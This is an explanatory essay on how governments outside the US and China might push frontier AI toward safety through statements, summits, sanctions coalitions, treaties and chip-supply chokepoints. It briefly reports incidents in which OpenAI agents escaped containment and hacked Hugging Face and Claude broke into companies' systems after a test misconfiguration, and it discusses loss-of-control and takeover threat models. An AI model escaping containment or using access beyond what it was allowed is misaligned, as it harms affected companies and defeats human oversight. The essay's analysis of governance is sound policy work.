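# Can governments outside the United States and China push the two powers toward safer AI?

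## Which governments are these, and what do they ask for?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of them. Some 190 outside governments bear the risks of these models without controlling their development. A few, such as Germany, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil, have enough economic or diplomatic weight to matter in a coalition, and diplomats call them middle powers. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", asking for safety tests and an international institution. Neither the United States nor China signed. Outside governments could try to get more than a statement through diplomacy, trade conditions or sanctions, but whether they can succeed depends first on how much they ask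 for.

AI models, investment and computing capacity are concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 credited American institutions with 40 of the notable models of 2024, Chinese institutions with 15 and the whole of Europe with 3. It put private investment in AI that year at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, excluding Chinese state funding. Computing capacity limits how large a model a company can train. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in its dataset of AI clusters and China 15%, though the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. Spending has risen steeply since. A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint in February 2026 forecast that American technology giants would invest about $650 billion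 in AI that year. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77% on 2025. American boards decide how to spend this money, including the part that builds data centres abroad.

States that build no frontier models are still exposed to their risks, most plainly through accidents. CNA, in *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic disclosed the same month that a wrongly configured test had left its model Claude connected to the internet, and that Claude had broken into three companies' systems. A government in Oslo or Singapore has no authority over such tests,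 but an escaped agent may well reach its citizens' computers. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he signed the call because safeguards have to cross borders as the risks do.

Misuse of AI crosses borders easily. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, told Politico that he worries about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems in lethal attacks, according to Infocom. Dependence on foreign AI is a slower risk and harder to see. A country that runs its hospitals, courts and power grid on foreign models cannot easily refuse a new version it doubts is safe, and it may have no experts of its own who can judge the version's safety.

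### Leverage, and two ways of using it

Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by granting or withholding something it wants. Governments can apply it through sanctions, which are economic penalties, such as asset freezes or bans on selling certain goods, meant to change the conduct of a state or its companies. They can also apply it through conditionality, which means granting a benefit such as trade or market access only if the other side meets a stated requirement. The column in Mint argued for conditionality. It said that a coalition of middle powers does not need to compete with the leading powers in building AI, and can instead open its markets, schools and hospitals only to companies that make measurable safety commitments.

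In practice, whether a requirement counts as a condition or a penalty depends on whether the developer already sells in the country. A safety test is a condition for a developer that must pass it before selling to a country's hospitals for the first time, but if a developer that already sells to them loses the contract for refusing the same test, the developer and its government will call that a penalty. American AI products are already in wide use, so many conditions that outside governments regard as ordinary regulation will look like sanctions to the US government.

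In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterring a state, which means keeping it from doing something it has not yet done, from compelling it, which means making it stop or undo something it is already doing. Compelling is usually harder. A compelled state has to change course in full view of its voters and rivals, while a deterred state can carry on as before and claim that it never meant to act. The side making a deterrent threat can also wait, whereas the side trying to compel must usually start applying pressure, keep it up until the target complies, and then persuade the target that the pressure will end. People also fight harder to keep what they have than to gain what they lack, and in this case the data centres are already built and investors are already waiting for a return.

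Most of what outside governments want would require compelling the leading powers to change course, because the companies are already training the models in question. States can avoid this by agreeing on a rule before a capability exists, when nobody has to give anything up yet. They may not have long to do so. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

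### A scale of demands

Four demands recur in the debate. In order of what they would cost the leading powers, from least to most, they are:

1. Incident reporting. Companies tell governments, and governments tell each other, when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm. The cost is some embarrassment, some legal exposure and the risk of giving away security details. Development goes on at the same speed.
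2. Independent testing before release. Qualified outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. The company loses time and has to open its systems to strangers. How much it loses depends on what follows a bad result: a test that ends in a published report costs far less than a test that can block the release.
3. Limits on training. Developers may not train models above an agreed level of computing power or capability, or may do so only with permission. This slows the work itself, and a leading power will accept it only if it believes that its rival is slowing too. It therefore needs verification, the means by which states check that others keep an agreement, and checking is hard when the activity takes place inside private data centres.
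4. A halt to work on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading powers would give up a prize that their companies are spending heavily to reach, for as long as the halt lasts. The coalition treaty drafted by the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI belongs here.

The second demand, testing before release, comes too late to prevent harm that arises while a company is training a model or using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of a company's own tests. If the gravest danger arises at these stages, outside governments that win this demand gain less than it seems.

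Even the more modest demands meet resistance. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the American government and industry set up a standards body, to which developers could voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek retelling of a Wall Street Journal report, the idea won support among some companies and some officials in the Trump administration. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it. The proposal was a voluntary, American-led version of the second demand, with no foreign government involved. Outside governments asking for a compulsory version would be in a weaker position, though they would have some allies inside the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both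 asked for a global body to set AI standards in speeches at the UN that September.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments first tried to settle such matters at a series of summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023 and called it a summit on AI safety. The United States and China both signed its declaration. According to the column in Mint, the Seoul summit dropped "Safety" from its title, the theme in Paris was "Action", and by the New Delhi summit in February 2026 it had become "Impact".

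The summits also produced less of substance over time. Seoul produced the Frontier Safety Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies. In Paris in February 2025, 61 states including China, Germany and India signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe AI, as tv3.lt reported in *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. The United States and Britain did not sign, and the American vice president, J. D. Vance, used his speech to criticise excessive regulation. New Delhi ended with a non-binding declaration and voluntary company pledges to study the effects of AI. The Paris statement would have required almost nothing of the United States on any of the four steps above, and its refusal to sign is a warning for anyone who hopes to win Washington over by asking for very little.

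Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that great powers had begun to use economic ties as weapons. He said that middle powers bargain from weakness when they negotiate with great powers alone, and should therefore act together. AI was one of his examples, as he did not want Canada to have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The speech was mainly about trade and security, but it gave governments worried about AI a reason to organise without waiting for either leading power. Carney has since proposed a global body for "technology stability" that would help to set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI in a speech at the London institute Chatham House in the autumn.

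### The Call for Control

The immediate push came from inside the industry. In early September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10% (*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, The Straits Times). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, a news agency report published by Digi.no, 2026). He began calling and messaging other leaders, and Carney answered within ten minutes that Canada would join.

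Støre and Stubb launched the result on 21 September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly's debates. The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is short and contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
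- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

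On the scale of demands, the statement covers incident reporting and independent testing but goes no further. Even these requests are weakly worded. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing, but only a government can make testing a legal requirement. The statement does not name a government that should do so, and it mentions neither the United States nor China. The proposed institution would convene states when a model crosses a threshold, but the signatories do not specify the thresholds or what the states would do after meeting. As Hindustan Times (2026) noted, the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets up no testing regime. Press reports that the leaders demanded "binding" measures overstate it.

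The Call also sets no penalty for companies or countries that ignore it, and it does not ask for a slowdown or pause. According to Infocom, the organisers deliberately left out a pause because they wanted to manage the risks while development continued, and because Stubb hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. He would like a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he kept the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. Employees of the AI companies had already gone further in *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It asked for tools rather than limits, but those tools would prepare for the third step on the scale, which the 20 governments did not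 address.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. The other 19 came from Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Reports of "22 countries" give the number of leaders, not states. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The text stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

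The group is broad and includes several governments that are not democracies. It is weaker as an economic bloc, because Britain, France, Italy, Poland, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were all missing from the first list of signatories. Some later accounts have been unclear about France, but no French leader is on the published list, and Stanciuc, Hindustan Times and Infocom all reported France as absent. France separately asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security that same week.

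These accounts record no formal American reply to the Call, but two speeches at the UN came close to one. On 22 September, Trump said the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. A day later Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, argued that the speed of progress was no reason to halt development or constrain it with new structures of global governance. Both speeches, summarised by Reporter.gr, rule out the kind of institution the signatories want. China did not sign the Call, and the same coverage mentions no reply from it. Meanwhile, The Jakarta Post reported in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) that American and Chinese officials were arranging their own channel for talking about AI.

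Two critics outside government found the Call too weak, though neither faulted its aims. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. In remarks that cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the American government could use existing European law and laws against computer intrusion, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. His criticism applies especially to the European signatories, which asked companies for tests without mentioning the legal powers they already hold. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, was friendlier. He told NBC News, in comments relayed by Finance.ua's *20 стран требуют создать глобальный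 регулятор искусственного интеллекта*, that governments would have to put diplomatic, political and financial capital behind the words.

### Britain, Paris and Geneva

Britain's absence was odd, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, used his General Assembly address that week to commit the country to leading work on a global AI agreement. He wants to pursue it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) suggested that Britain could strengthen its own position by coordinating the middle powers, and noted that British ministers were considering a law requiring serious AI incidents to be reported. Such a law would bring the least burdensome demand on the scale into force in one country without waiting for a treaty.

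On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants in Paris and by video link. They included leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone, the American treasury secretary, and executives of seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists no Chinese official among the participants. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which includes the Call for Control among the efforts that led to it.

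In it, governments, developers and researchers also committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and to publishing the non-sensitive results. Developers promised to disclose known risks, give independent experts access and build in ways to shut their systems down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The liability promise may matter most to governments outside the United States and China, because it could one day allow the victims of a foreign company's accident to sue.

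All of this, like the earlier Call for Control, stays within the first two steps of the scale. The French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The progress since September was in who took part. Companies that build frontier models signed, and a member of the American cabinet attended, seven weeks after President Trump had rejected global controls at the UN. His attendance doesn't commit the United States to anything, but it suggests that the American position is more flexible than Trump's speech implied, at least while the demands remain modest. The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park is planned for Geneva in June 2027, during Britain's year at the head of the G20.

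## What would a sanctions coalition look like?

The leaders who signed the Call for Control attached no penalties to it. In 2025, Conjecture and ControlAI proposed a far harsher international agreement. Its members would restrict trade with countries outside it and punish any country that works towards superintelligence (ASI), including the United States and China. They would begin without waiting for either power to agree. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht sees no way that Washington would give in to such pressure, though he calls the plan an honest account of what the attempt would take.

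### The Vassal's Wager

The case for such a drastic plan rests on how bad the alternatives look. The proposal builds on an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI systems took over most AI research. The country with the best AI would improve its AI fastest, so its lead would grow until it could overpower every other state, a position the paper calls a decisive strategic advantage. If no agreement prevents the race, the paper predicts one of three outcomes: one leading power dominates the world, the trailing power attacks before it is too late, or humans lose control of the AI systems.

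A middle power can do little about this alone, since it lacks the means to compete. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the leading powers by withholding supplies for AI chips, but the authors expect both powers to build domestic supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers could threaten to use their nuclear arsenals, but the authors consider this far too unreliable a deterrent. The remaining strategy, which the authors call the Vassal's Wager, is to ally with one leading power and hope that it wins the race and respects its ally's sovereignty afterwards.

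The wager succeeds only if the ally develops ASI first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and then leaves the smaller country alone even though nobody could force it to. If, for illustration, each of these had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen about one time in four.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI will bring one country overwhelming power. If progress levels off before then, siding with Washington or Beijing looks much more like an ordinary alliance, which many governments have benefited from. Chatham House considers aligning with a leading power the most rational option for some states, such as those with acute security threats or limited technical capacity. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which depends on American technology but is also valued as a partner for its investments. A junior partner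 has few options, though, if the larger power's priorities change. The Emirates also signed the Call for Control, so a government can evidently ally itself with a leading power while asking for limits on AI. But only a government that takes the danger of ASI very seriously would consider joining a sanctions pact against its ally.

### From trade limits to isolation

For its rules on AI, the proposal relies on a verification framework that other people have designed, which would define the forbidden research and let states check on one another. The proposal focuses on how a group of countries could push everyone else into that framework when few have joined at the start.

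Once the agreement takes effect, members would stop or restrict exports of AI-relevant hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them. These limits would apply to every non-member, whether or not it is doing anything dangerous. They would slow AI work outside the coalition and give other countries a commercial reason to join. Conjecture and ControlAI cite the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents.

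The import limits would hurt members immediately. A hospital in Munich or Toronto could lose access to the American AI tools it already uses, with nothing comparable to replace them. The supplier would lose a customer but still have its home market. A coalition could reduce the harm to its members by restricting only the newest models, but that would also weaken the pressure.

In the next stage, the agreement would define a series of red lines, each marking a kind of AI research and development outside the verification framework that is more dangerous than the last. It would also fix in advance what members do when a country crosses one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. Targeted sanctions usually fall on particular companies or officials, while an embargo stops whole categories of trade.

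Schelling saw that one difficulty in compelling a state is convincing it that the pressure will end if it complies. Fixing the penalties beforehand deals with this, because a government that knows which research brings which penalty also knows what it has to stop. Members would also not have to negotiate a new response during each crisis, when some would be looking for a reason not to act. But a fixed scale gives developers a reason to keep their research just below each threshold, and it only works if members can agree that someone has crossed one. The evidence will often be inside a private data centre in a country that hasn't agreed to inspections.

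All members would apply each penalty at the same time. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chipmaking machines, Washington or Beijing could concentrate its retaliation on the Netherlands. If thirty countries acted together, the target would have to spread its retaliation across all of them or choose whom to punish. It may well punish only some, and offer the weaker members a separate deal.

American leaders would have good reason to doubt that a government would impose the penalties at the upper end of the scale. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a government that promises years ahead to cut off all trade with it is promising to cause a recession at home. The lower penalties are more credible because they cost less, but for the same reason they may not change much.

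Conjecture and ControlAI concede that their plan depends on starting early, because leaders who believed that ASI was within reach would accept huge temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even full isolation might not stop them. Starting early matters more now than in 2025, given the signs in *Pacing the Frontier* that automated AI research may be close.

### Who would have to sign?

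The agreement would take effect only when its signatories represent at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, a government could sign without losing anything or provoking anyone, and each new signature would show the others that they were not alone. Conjecture and ControlAI chose this threshold because they thought it was high enough to put real pressure on the United States and China, and low enough to reach without either of them.

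The IMF put world GDP in 2025 at about $117 trillion, and the UN put world population at about 8.2 billion, so a coalition needs roughly $23 trillion of GDP and 1.65 billion people. The table applies the test to the 20 countries that signed the Call for Control and to some larger groups, using rounded IMF and UN estimates for 2025.

| Group | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population | Passes? |
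|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 signatories | $18 trillion | 15% | 0.5 billion | 6% | No |
| Signatories and the rest of the EU | $29 trillion | 25% | 0.8 billion | 9% | No |
| Signatories, the rest of the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea | $40 trillion | 34% | 1.0 billion | 12% | No |
| Signatories and India | $22 trillion | 19% | 2.0 billion | 24% | No |
| Signatories, the rest of the EU and India | $34 trillion | 29% | 2.2 billion | 27% | Yes |

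The signatories fall short of both the GDP and population thresholds. Adding the whole EU would put them over the GDP threshold but less than halfway to the population threshold, and adding the other rich democracies would barely narrow that gap. Newer figures might move a share by a point or so, which could change the result for the signatories and India but for no other group. Measuring GDP at purchasing power parity would lower the rich countries' share and raise India's.

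India's participation would matter most. With India, the 20 signatories would need only one more large economy, such as France, Britain, Japan or Brazil. Without it, the signatories and the EU would have to recruit at least four populous countries, for example Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. All four urgently need cheap foreign AI and good relations with both leading powers. So does India, whose software industry earns much of its income from American clients.

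In practice, the EU would have to join the coalition as a whole. Its members share a single trade policy, so Germany or Spain could not restrict imports of American AI services alone. EU sanctions normally need the agreement of every member government, so Hungary or Italy could block the coalition's penalties even if Germany and Spain wanted them. Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call, but her signature does not replace that agreement.

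Even these figures overstate the coalition's likely size, because they include every government that signed a non-binding statement, whether or not it would impose sanctions. Economic size is also only a rough guide to leverage over AI. Taiwan produces less than 1% of the world's GDP but makes most of the world's AI chips, and a coalition could meet both thresholds without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

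### The predicted tipping point

After that, Conjecture and ControlAI expect each new member to raise the economic cost of staying out, so that more countries join, until the leading powers themselves find it in their interest to join. Either of them could badly damage its rival by joining first, because the one left outside would face the rest of the world and its main competitor together. For example, the coalition in the last row of the table has 29% of world GDP, which would rise to about 45% if China joined or about 55% if the United States did.

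A rough inequality shows what has to be true for a leading power to join. It gains by joining when

S + F > W + R

where S is the cost of sanctions and lost trade if it stays out, F is the harm it expects from losing control of its own AI if it keeps racing, W is what it expects to win by racing, and R is the extra harm it expects from a rival's victory if it stops. A growing coalition raises S. It also lowers R, provided that its members can actually stop the rival.

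The prediction therefore needs several assumptions:

- The sanctions must cost a leading power more than it expects to gain from continuing, after allowing for its fears. The closer its leaders think they are to ASI, the harder this becomes.
- The coalition must be able to detect and stop a rival that keeps racing. Otherwise the first power to join may simply hand over the lead.
- Members must stay in the coalition while both leading powers press them individually to leave.
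- The coalition must grow before the leading powers can replace what it withholds, and before they automate AI research.
- Both leading powers must believe that the coalition would treat them alike, and lift the penalties once they join.

The second assumption looks the weakest. Sanctions take years to work, while the leading power might need only months to finish the race. Joining first is most attractive to the power that thinks it is losing, since it has less chance of winning to give up and gains partners against the leader. For most of the race so far, that power has been China. But if China joined first, many in Washington would see the coalition's safety agreement as a Chinese-led embargo, and the United States, the last and most important member, might be harder to win over.

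Fear of an AI catastrophe might restrain the two powers where sanctions cannot. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model superpowers that weigh technological supremacy against the risk of a catastrophe. Once the perceived harm from losing control is large enough relative to the other quantities, each state does best by imposing a moratorium. In the inequality above, a large enough F outweighs everything else, with or without a coalition. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, makes a simpler claim in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

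The model shows that a moratorium can be rational, which counters the common view that states are bound to race. It cannot show that American or Chinese leaders are close to choosing one. Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that people around the world increasingly see ASI as a risk, but the choice depends on how a few officials in Washington and Beijing see it. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. If the model is right, outside governments might do more by documenting accidents and publishing test results than by restricting trade, because a state's choice in the model depends on how dangerous it believes ASI to be.

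### Can AI research count as an armed attack?

Conjecture and ControlAI add a last resort beyond economic isolation. Members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that in extreme cases they could claim the right of self-defence. They would need that claim to use force against another country, but not to impose economic penalties, because the UN Charter bans the use of force and not the refusal to trade.

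The Charter allows two exceptions to its ban. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto it. The other exception is Article 51, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force and held that arming rebels in another country did not qualify. A company that trains a model in its own country uses no force against anyone. If the model later escaped and accidentally caused a disaster abroad, the company's government might owe compensation, but the disaster would not be an armed attack.

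Some lawyers read Article 51 as allowing self-defence only once an attack has begun, but many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. In 2004, a UN panel on security threats similarly accepted force against an imminent attack but said that a state worried about a more distant danger should go to the Security Council.

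The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. The reactor was at least plausibly part of a weapons programme. An AI project would be harder to classify, because the same research serves medicine and commerce, and experts disagree about whether it would lead to ASI.

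The clause is easiest to defend under a looser view of imminence. The American and British governments have argued, mainly about terrorism, that the gravity of a threat matters as well as its timing, and that a state may act if it is unlikely to get a later chance. Someone who believes that ASI would be irreversible could say that the last chance comes during its development. But even on this view somebody must be preparing an attack, and an AI developer usually is not. States that accept the clause would therefore be accepting a new ground for using force. Members could agree among themselves not to complain about such action, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that never signed it, and the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

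### Starting with Washington and Beijing inside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that has the same goal but the opposite starting point, with the United States and China running a system that other countries join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) makes the two powers the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the agreement's technical body.

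Members of the agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in mid-2025, took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would halt frontier development. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility.

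Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because a limit on computing power alone would soon do very little if those methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2×10^22, barely above the level at which monitoring starts.

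They insist on including both leading powers because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They believe that if both powers joined, nearly every other country would follow, and sanctions could deal with the rest.

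MIRI's draft agreement puts most of its pressure on countries that haven't joined, starting with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. The agreement's council can also call for sanctions on a member that breaks the rules. But its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, and the sanctions would then threaten only other countries. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

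Force is a last resort here too. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict, but one of the agreement's articles cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council must come first, and any action must be necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes are evidence that states will use force to stop a technology they fear, but they do not make such force lawful. The objections to the coalition's self-defence clause apply equally to this one.

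MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. To explain why rivals would accept such large sacrifices, MIRI's *The Coalition* compares ASI with Nazi Germany, against which the Soviet Union and the Western Allies fought together. But by the time that alliance formed, German armies were deep inside Soviet territory and nobody needed persuading that the threat was real, whereas American and Chinese leaders have no such common view of ASI.

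The two plans could be combined. Conjecture and ControlAI cite the articles on training, chips and research in MIRI's draft as an example of rules that their coalition's members might adopt, so a sanctions coalition could supply the pressure that MIRI's plan lacks. But the members would then have used their leverage to bring in two powers that would immediately take charge. Under MIRI's draft, the members could request inspections and recommend amendments, but the council could refuse. They would do better to demand seats on the council before lifting any penalties. Scher and colleagues leave room for this, as they expect that the council may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The most likely candidates are the countries whose companies supply the chip industry.

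## Could they cut off the supplies AI depends on?

Outside governments could slow the growth of AI computing, because companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply the chip industry with things that nobody else can replace quickly. But these governments could not switch off the chips already running in American and Chinese data centres. The governments that could cut supplies fastest did not sign the Call for Control.

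### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. They coat each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. Each machine needs mirrors from Zeiss and a laser from Trumpf, two German companies that are ASML's only suppliers of those parts. A step like this is a chokepoint because few suppliers can perform it and buyers cannot soon replace them.

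Japan's economy ministry says Japanese companies have about 30% of the world market for chipmaking equipment and about half of the market for the main materials. Japanese companies make roughly 90% of the world's photoresist, and Tokyo Electron sells about the same share of the machines that apply it to wafers.

Taiwan's TSMC then makes the processors. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC claims 34% of a market defined broadly to include packaging, testing and the output of companies such as Intel. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share at about 70% in 2025, counting only chips made under contract for other companies. Both figures understate its importance for AI. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). TSMC makes the main processors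 for all three.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for the processor to run at full speed. Counterpoint Research estimated that the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung sold about four-fifths of this memory in late 2025. The American company Micron sold nearly all the rest, and makes much of it in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package, and mostly Taiwanese manufacturers build the packages into servers. Most of these servers go to the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there, and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

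The table compares these chokepoints with the signatures that the President of the Republic of Finland published in September. The timings are rough.

| Supply | Main suppliers | Did their governments sign at launch? | When a cut would slow the supply of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with Zeiss and Trumpf | Yes (Netherlands, Germany) | After a year or more |
| Servicing of those machines | ASML | Yes (Netherlands) | Within weeks or months |
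| Photoresist and other materials | Japanese companies | No | Within months, as stocks run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung | No | Within weeks or months |
| Finished AI processors | TSMC | No | Within weeks |

Taiwan could hardly have signed, because it is not a member of the UN and none of the signatories has formal diplomatic relations with it. Taiwan has the most leverage over American AI, but it also has the strongest reason never to use it, because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and in November 2026 both joined an American-led pact to protect AI supply chains, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported.

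### How soon would each cut work?

If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, every existing chip factory would keep running. Chipmakers buy new machines mainly to expand or to make finer circuits, and a new factory takes years to build and equip.

The Dutch would also struggle to aim such a ban at American AI companies. These companies get most of their chips from Taiwan, so a ban on exports to the United States alone would mainly hurt the factories that Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron run or are building there. To slow Nvidia's supply, the Netherlands would have to stop deliveries to Taiwan. If Taiwan agreed with the embargo, it could stop exporting the chips itself without Dutch help, and if it disagreed, the Dutch would be punishing a third party.

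Ending maintenance would take effect sooner. ASML supplies its customers with spare parts and software, and keeps engineers near their factories. Without this help, the machines would gradually stop working as parts failed. But the machines that matter most for American AI are in Taiwan and South Korea.

Photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers cannot stockpile years of it. This makes a Japanese ban more threatening than the material's low price suggests. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. South Korean factories never shut, because Japan kept granting licences. A government that restricts a replaceable material without stopping production may therefore lose its leverage and gain nothing.

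Withholding finished processors or memory would take effect fastest, because the companies building data centres install new chips as they arrive. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, an American company that supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of its second-quarter shipments. Losing even one quarter's shipments would be a serious setback for a customer growing at that pace.

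The embargo would also hurt its own members. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). TSMC delivers finished chips to Nvidia, which decides who buys them. To spare Japan, Taiwan would need to license exports by final user and then stop anyone from reselling the chips.

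### What would a full stop to new chips change?

Suppose the world's installed AI computing power is 100 units and would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year. If all deliveries of new chips stopped today, developers would still have 100 units at the end of the year, 60% less than the 250 they expected.

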